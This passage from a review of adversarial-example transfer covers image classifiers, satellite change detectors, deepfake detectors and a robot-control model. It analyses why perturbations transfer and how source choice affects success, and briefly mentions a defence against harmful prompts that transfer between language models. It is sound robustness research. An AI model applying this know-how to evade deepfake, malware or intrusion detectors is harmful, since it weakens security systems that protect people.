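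Standard sources did better in some closely related pairs. Samples made on the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the standard EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.35%, compared with 22.90% for samples from the robust B0. The same happened between two DenseNets and between the two transformers. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard network from that family, while a robust source is the safer choice against an unknown target. The transformer-to-transformer row is the least reliable because each of its figures comes from a single pair of networks.

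### State-space models and shared encoders

State-space image models such as Vision Mamba pass a state from one patch to the next instead of using attention. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that, of the transformers tested, adversarial examples transferred most readily between Vision Mamba and DeiT, followed by the original ViT. Vision Mamba's overall layout is similar to ViT's, with Mamba blocks in place of attention blocks. The layout may therefore matter more to transfer than the mechanism inside the blocks, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

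*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for attackers. It tests six networks that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place taken at different times and map where the land cover has changed, and from what to what. Two of the networks were convolutional, two used transformers and two used Mamba. Yu and colleagues altered both images using ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 2/255.

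They define success as the relative fall in the F-score, a measure that combines how many changes the network finds with how many of its reported changes are right. If the F-score falls from 80 to 20, for example, the attack scores 75%. The average was 88.11% on the network used to make the samples and 4.43% on the others. These are the results for the transformer and Mamba networks:

| Source | Target: BGSNet (transformer) | Target: CPGNet (transformer) | Target: ChangeMamba | Target: FoBa (Mamba) |
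|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGSNet | 89.20% | 12.76% | 3.55% | 3.05% |
| CPGNet | 26.59% | 89.59% | 7.29% | 6.18% |
| ChangeMamba | 4.72% | 5.82% | 89.69% | 10.34% |
| FoBa | 4.50% | 5.07% | 11.54% | 85.20% |

The highest transfer rate in the study, 26.59%, was between BGSNet and CPGNet, which use the same encoder, PVTv2-B2, to extract features from images. The next-strongest transfer was between the Mamba networks, which use two sizes of the same type of encoder. Attacks rarely transferred between the two convolutional networks, which have different encoders, with rates of 0.62% and 1.05%.

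Many of the low rates are no higher than the effect of shifting the images by up to one pixel without any attack, which lowered the F-score by 1.4% to 3.2%. But Yu and colleagues did not try any method designed to improve transfer, and they warn against treating the low average as evidence of security. They also call the link with shared encoders an association, because the networks differ in other ways.

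Similar evidence comes from models that control robots. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes attacks on OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker optimises a visible patch on a different model, one that takes images and text but does not control a robot. OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its simulated tasks without a patch. The results depended on the model used to make the patch:

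| Source model | What it shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | direct ancestor, with the same visual encoder and language model | 33.2–41.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | language model | 43.8–44.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | neither | close to the result for a random patch |

The ranges cover three versions of the attack. The paper concludes from the first two rows that sharing a language model isn't enough for strong transfer. Prismatic-7B's advantage over LLaVA was 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the version. This advantage may not come from the visual encoder alone, because OpenVLA's developers built it directly from Prismatic-7B, so the two models share more than the encoder.

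### Separating architecture, pretraining and training data

In all these comparisons, networks that share one thing tend to share others. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, designed an experiment to separate them. A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained one detector for every combination of:

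- six backbones, the main body of the network: three convolutional and three transformers
- two kinds of pretraining: on ImageNet or on face recognition
- five sets of deepfakes: face swaps, copied facial expressions, entirely synthetic faces, edited faces, or all of these

This gave 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated pictures to make the detector classify them as authentic, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

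One study attacked detectors of manipulated images with a version of AutoAttack and with CW-EOT, which uses a Carlini-Wagner margin and averages over random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise so that the adversarial image still works after small changes. Both attacks succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on the detector they targeted directly. On other detectors, the average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT, counting only images that the target had correctly identified as manipulated before the attack.

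To measure the effect of a shared backbone, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that had the same combination of pretraining and deepfake data and differed only in whether the backbones matched. They then averaged the differences over all the combinations, and did the same for the other factors. The figures are the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when source and target share each factor:

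| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Family (convolutional or transformer), with different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight differences were statistically significant. The division between convolutional networks and transformers, the focus of most earlier studies, had one of the two smallest effects under AutoAttack and the smallest under CW-EOT. Matching the source model's backbone to the target's mattered most under AutoAttack, while matching their pretraining did under CW-EOT.

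Detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining presumably started from the same weights. If so, the backbone figures include some effect of shared weights as well as shared design. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Many of the detectors were also poor at recognising types of deepfake they had not been trained on.

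An average over sources can make a target look safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the available altered versions of a picture fooled the target. The success rate was 64.48%, even though they excluded sources with the target's backbone and sources whose training data included all of the target's. This is an upper bound, since an attacker would have to try 60 or 80 altered versions of each picture and find out which one worked.

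### Why similar experiments give such different rates

The 4.43% from satellite images can't be compared directly with the 63% that GRA achieved on transformers. Yu and colleagues allowed an eighth of the perturbation that Wang and colleagues did, and used plain PGD, which is nearly the same as the basic iterative method, the attack that transferred least well in Wang and colleagues' comparison. No experiment has applied both protocols to the same networks, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the networks.

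The tasks also differ in what counts as a successful attack. An attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted label to any of the other 999. A change detector labels every pixel, so an attack that changes only a few of those labels barely lowers the F-score. A deepfake detector has only two labels, but the attack has to change the label from manipulated to authentic.

Even for a single experiment, the transfer rate depends on how success is defined. In Awad and colleagues' tests, adversarial samples made on standard convolutional networks lowered the standard transformer's accuracy from 83.8% to 52.4%. One could report this as an error rate of 47.6%, a loss of 31.4 percentage points or a relative loss of 37%. Under Liu and colleagues' targeted criterion, the rate would probably be close to zero.

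Shared training data does not by itself explain why transfer is often strong on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues also trained their networks on a shared set of images, but adversarial samples rarely transferred between them. In the deepfake experiment, sharing data had a large effect under one attack and a small one under the other.

Some studies don't limit perturbations by a norm. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes an attack that searches for natural-looking transformations of an image. The resulting images transferred to convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models better than those from other query-based attacks, but the transfer rates can't be compared with rates measured under norm limits of 8/255 or 16/255.

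Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, limit the perturbation by keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels. This allows a root-mean-square change of up to 25.5 out of 255, about the same as in Liu and colleagues' tables. Warnecke and Rieck's attack adds a filtered copy of the image to itself, using a single 3 × 3 filter that they optimise once and then apply to every image. It fooled three convolutional networks between 30% and 80% of the time, and filters made for one network also worked well on the others. A filter with only nine values can hold very little information about any particular network. Untargeted attacks of this size can therefore transfer fairly often between convolutional networks without exploiting anything specific to the source network.

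## Why samples transfer between some models and not others

Adversarial samples made on one network often fool another, which suggests that they don't come from random flaws in individual networks. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ over what the two models must have in common: similar weights, nearby decision boundaries, reliance on the same features of the data, or similar input gradients.

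### A shared linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first of these explanations in 2014, as part of their argument that near-linear behaviour causes adversarial samples. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, so a perturbation that works against it should work against all the networks.

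This explanation predicts that models will also agree on the wrong class. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial samples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which is not. The table shows how often each gave the same wrong class as the maxout network:

| Samples counted | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
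| All that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only those that fooled both models | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives transfer rates of about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network.

The linear model agreed with the maxout network much more often, as predicted. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also high for a supposedly non-linear model, since picking one of nine wrong classes at random would give 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier about as often (53.6%), and concluded that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that altered digits of any kind tend to look like the same few classes, and they report no baseline that would rule this out. They acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the maxout network's mistakes or all the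 mistakes that transfer.

The hypothesis that large networks all resemble one linear classifier fits ImageNet less well. Liu and colleagues found that the networks' input gradients were almost perpendicular, and that targeted samples, which are made to produce a chosen wrong class, hardly ever transferred from one network to another. Under the hypothesis, the gradients should point in similar directions and the chosen class should carry over.

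### Counting shared directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated how many independent directions lead from an image to an error. The more such directions each of two models has, the more likely it is that some will fool both.

Their method relies on a linear approximation of the loss. A step of length ε straight along the gradient g raises the loss by ε‖g‖. If an error requires the loss to rise by γ, a step in another direction still works as long as its cosine similarity with the gradient is at least:

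α = γ/(ε‖g‖)

The paper prints this fraction upside down. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/α² directions can work. For example, if a full step along the gradient raises the loss by five times as much as necessary, α is 0.2 and at most 25 directions can work.

Tramèr and colleagues applied this to two pairs of MNIST networks, with perturbations of length 5. They then tried random perturbations of the same length within the space that the directions span:

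| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random perturbations that fool the source | Random perturbations that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Adversarial samples evidently fill a continuous region with many dimensions, and two networks can share much of it. In the convolutional pair, only about two of the perpendicular directions per image transferred on average, yet most random mixtures of the directions did. This is probably because a mixture can align more closely with the gradient than any single direction in it.

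The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions depends on the perturbation's size, ε. Under the linear approximation, doubling ε quadruples the number of directions. A perturbation of length 5 is large for MNIST, since it amounts to a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel.

They also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. Starting from a digit, they moved in a fixed direction and recorded where each model changed its label. They did this for adversarial directions, random directions, and the direction of the nearest digit from another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary. For example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the digit, moving toward the nearest digit from another class, and other models' boundaries were within 1 of it.

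So an attacker who goes a little past the source's boundary will usually cross the target's too. This held even when the target was adversarially trained. The source's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.63, compared with 0.32 for an undefended target. A perturbation of length 5 is more than long enough to cross both. Samples made on a linear SVM were an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how their SVM handled multiple classes.

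### A dataset on which transfer fails

Nearby boundaries explain why samples transfer, but not why the boundaries are close in the first place. Part of the answer may be the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted every digit by a length of 4 towards the other class. They needed no source model to do this, yet the shift fooled every kind of classifier they tried:

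| Classifier | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They treat each classifier as feature-extracting layers followed by a linear layer. They prove that the shift fools a classifier at least some of the time if two conditions hold: the final weights line up well enough with the difference between the class averages, and the earlier layers roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network didn't meet the second condition, and it was the hardest to fool.

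The same approach worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that a classifier labels as malware or benign. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

One might conclude that any two models for the same task will share adversarial samples if both are accurate and neither is robust. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a dataset that disproves this. They again used 3s and 7s, on which FGSM-style samples of length 4 had transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two pixels in the centre of each image new values:

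- in every 3, one of the two pixels is positive and the other negative
- in every 7, both are positive or both are negative

The product of the two pixels is therefore negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it can identify the class from this product alone. A linear model can only add weighted pixels. Each pixel is positive in some images of each digit and negative in others, so neither pixel helps it.

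After training on these images, both models still had adversarial samples close to the original images, but the samples no longer transferred. Reversing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic model, while ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear one.

The counterexample proves that accuracy and vulnerability don't guarantee transfer, even when both models receive exactly the same inputs. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real datasets contain such patterns. The counterexample also gives a defender little security, because an attacker who knows both weaknesses can combine the two perturbations and fool both models.

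### Non-robust features

The two central pixels are a feature that one model uses and the other ignores. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary datasets contain many features that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change to each input that the budget allows. For example, if the average is 0.8 and the attacker can lower it by 0.3, it is still 0.5, so the feature is robustly useful. If another feature's average is 0.4 and the attacker can lower it by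 0.6, it falls to −0.2 and the feature tends to point to the wrong class, so this feature is useful but non-robust.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using both robust and non-robust features. Since non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network should also reverse them in another.

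To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the image its target class.
4. Relabel the image as the target class.
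5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the relabelled images.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

An altered dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. If the perturbation were meaningless noise, the new classifier should learn nothing about real cats from it. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
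| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Under a fixed rule that labels every dog a "cat", a classifier that relied on the shape of a dog would call ordinary dogs cats. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the new classifier must have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to unaltered images. Random relabelling is a weaker test because the perturbations may also slightly alter robust features, and a follow-up analysis found that this alone could provide a little accuracy.

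To link this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial samples. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across only five architectures.

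A published comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised the possibility that the new classifier copies the old one from its labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new classifier can't be copying weights, because the experiment works across architectures. It could be copying features, which is what they hypothesized.

### Adversarial samples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial samples work this way. He made targeted samples on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but added a second goal. While the perturbation pushed this network towards the target class, it also had to keep ten other ResNet-18s, trained from different starting weights, at the correct answer. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moved every label to the next class. The results below are for a budget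 of 8/255:

| | Ordinary PGD samples | Nakkiran's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the source network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Get the target class from a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on them, with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on them, with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The second row is not very surprising, because Nakkiran had optimised the samples not to fool ten networks of the same kind. The last two rows are more informative. A classifier trained on his samples learned to recognise the visible object and give it the shifted label, so the perturbations apparently contained no useful information about the target class.

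He also gave an example of where such flaws could come from, in which the task is to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting to the wrong labels must have caused the weakness.

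In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial samples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since samples without useful features did not transfer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about why adversarial samples exist, as both sets of experiments support that link.

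### The same features under different training methods

If non-robust features belong to the data, they should be useful however a network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with four training methods. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three don't use labels:

- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image
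- masked image modelling, which hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in
- diffusion, which trains it to remove noise

One study made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, as extracted from supervised networks. It used four methods to train networks on each version, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's output. The score is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. The lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features had worked well under supervised training.

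Li and colleagues also tested transfer directly and found that samples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3), but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained with contrastive learning. They conclude that the training method matters much more than the architecture, and that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

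Whether this makes the features "not real" depends on the definition. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every training method, whereas Ilyas and colleagues require only that it predict labels. The 2019 theory can still explain transfer between supervised classifiers, but it must account for the training method as well as the data. This fits the speech results, where samples transferred among models with self-supervised pretraining but not from those models to ones without it.

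### Robust networks as sources

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features. On the simplest reading of the theory, adversarially trained networks should therefore be poor sources, at least against ordinary targets. The evidence is mixed:

- Awad and colleagues found that they were better sources on average, against both ordinary and robust targets.
- *RobustBlack* (2024) found the opposite for an ordinary ResNet-50, which ordinary sources fooled more often by an average of 35.19 percentage points. Against robust targets, robust sources were ahead by 6.42 points.
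- *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and took one source from each tenth of the ranking. Across nine attacks on the other defended models, the source's robustness was not a significant factor.

The *RobustBlack* results fit the theory best, because each kind of source model worked better against targets of the same kind. The disagreement with Awad and colleagues may come from perturbation size, because their attack made much larger changes than their robust networks were trained to resist. A network can be "robust" to small changes and still rely on features that larger changes can reverse. The theory's prediction therefore depends on perturbation size, which makes it harder to test.

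### Gradients that can be measured

A network's gradients are easier to measure than its features. Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by three quantities: the size of the target model's input gradients, how well the source model's gradients align with the target's, and how much the source's loss varies.

The first two follow from the same linear approximation as before. If the attacker takes a step of length ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about:

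ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The two-input classifier from the first section can serve as the target. It has weights (3, −2), which have a length of 3.61, and gives its input a score of 0.3. The attacker takes a step of length 0.15 against the weights of various linear sources, trying to push the target's score below 0:

| Source weights | Cosine with the target | Change in the target's score | New score | Label |
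|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2), the target itself | 1 | −0.54 | −0.24 | changed |
| (2, 0) | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.15 | changed |
| (2, 1) | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.03 | unchanged |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | unchanged |

The cosine for the second source, for example, is (3 × 2 − 2 × 0)/(3.61 × 2) = 0.83. To change the label, the attacker needs a step of 0.083 with full access to the target, 0.1 with the second source and about 0.17 with the third. A step of any length along the last source's gradient will not change the label.

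The size of the target's gradient matters just as much. Suppose the target had weights of (1.5, −1) and a constant of 0.15, so that the input still scored 0.3. The second source would then lower the score by only 0.225, and the label would not change. Demontis and colleagues find that regularisation, which keeps the gradients small, can make a target more robust. However, the gradient has to be small relative to the score. Halving the weights without adding the constant would also halve the score, so the attack would still work.

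The third quantity concerns the search for the sample. A complex source can have an uneven loss with many local peaks, and an attack may climb one that exists only in that network. Retraining the same architecture on different data would move the peak. A simpler source has a smoother loss, so the attack is more likely to find a direction that also raises other models' loss. Simple models should therefore often be better sources, even against complex targets. In the 2016 transfer matrix, logistic regression was a better source than the neural network against most targets, although FGSM may have been a weak attack on that network.

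Demontis and colleagues confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models ranging from logistic regression to random forests and convolutional networks. Their account mostly restates the others in measurable terms, since shared weights or shared features would both produce aligned gradients. But it doesn't explain why two networks' gradients align, and an attacker without access to the target can't compute the alignment.

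### Predicting transfer from similarity

Researchers have recently looked for measures of similarity between networks that predict transfer before anyone runs an attack. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, researchers feed the same inputs to two networks and record which inputs produce similar activations within each network. The score is close to 1 if these patterns match, for example if each network produces similar activations for two dog photographs and different activations for a truck. This holds even if the networks' layers have different numbers of units. If the patterns are unrelated, the score is close to 0.

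*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used similarity scores to predict transfer rates for Carlini-Wagner and several black-box attacks, and reported a mean squared error close to zero. A low error was easy to achieve for these attacks because the rates for each source network differed by at most 0.1. Always guessing the middle of that range would give an error of at most 0.0025. In a clear exception to the link between similarity and transfer, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNasNet, but the transfer rate between them was among the lowest.

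Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend testing a model with samples from both similar and dissimilar sources. Networks with different internal representations probably have different adversarial regions, so using both kinds of source covers more of the possible attacks. They suggest a CKA above about 0.55 for similar sources and below about 0.35 for dissimilar ones. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so few would qualify as either. The paper presents a framework but no new experiments.

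CKA may also be the wrong measure. Stitching, another way to compare networks, connects the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and tests how well the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that a version of CKA can differ considerably from the similarity measured by stitching. Two networks could therefore organise images alike without using the same information to classify them.

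Other measures are more specific to attacks or to one kind of data. To help choose a source, Wang and colleagues use AdvSM, which they compute on 100 images that all the systems classify correctly. For network-intrusion detectors, *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) predicts transfer from a weighted sum of scores for feature alignment, architecture similarity and data similarity. It fits the weights to observed success rates on a single dataset and argues that more datasets would not change the findings much. That seems optimistic, since Patil and colleagues found much weaker transfer between detectors trained on different datasets.

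All these predictions rely on correlation, and similar networks usually have several things in common, as the satellite-image networks with shared encoders did. A better test would change the similarity on purpose. *AnchorRep* (2026) does this to defend language models against harmful prompts developed on another model. It trains a small add-on that lowers the CKA between the defended model's activations on harmful prompts and those of a second, frozen model. If shared representations cause transfer, fewer attacks should transfer. But the add-on may change how the model handles harmful prompts in other ways, so a lower success rate would not prove that reduced similarity caused it.

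### Which explanations cover recurrent networks

Only the linear explanation directly covers recurrent networks, because Goodfellow and colleagues included the LSTM among their near-linear designs. If an LSTM and a feed-forward network both resemble the linear classifier for a task, samples should transfer between them. In the closest thing to a test of this on text, Anderson and colleagues attacked an LSTM with words chosen by a simple word-count model. The attack lowered the LSTM's accuracy, but swapping opinion words can change a review's meaning, so some of the new answers may have been right.

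Demontis and colleagues' three quantities apply to any model with input gradients, including an unfolded recurrent network, but their experiments did not include a recurrent network. Tramèr and colleagues' proof could also apply to an unfolded network that reads a fixed number of steps, if its recurrent layers preserve the direction between the class averages. Their experiments used only digits and malware features, and no recurrent models.

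The experiments on non-robust features, by Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Li and colleagues, all used images. Their definition of a feature would also apply to text, but the definition of "non-robust" requires a set of small changes that don't alter the true label. A norm limit roughly defines this set for images. Applying the definition to text would first require deciding which word replacements count as small.

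Gradient alignment would be easier to check. An LSTM and a convolutional network can read the same word embeddings, so a researcher could compute both models' input gradients for each review and measure the cosine between them, which none of these studies did.
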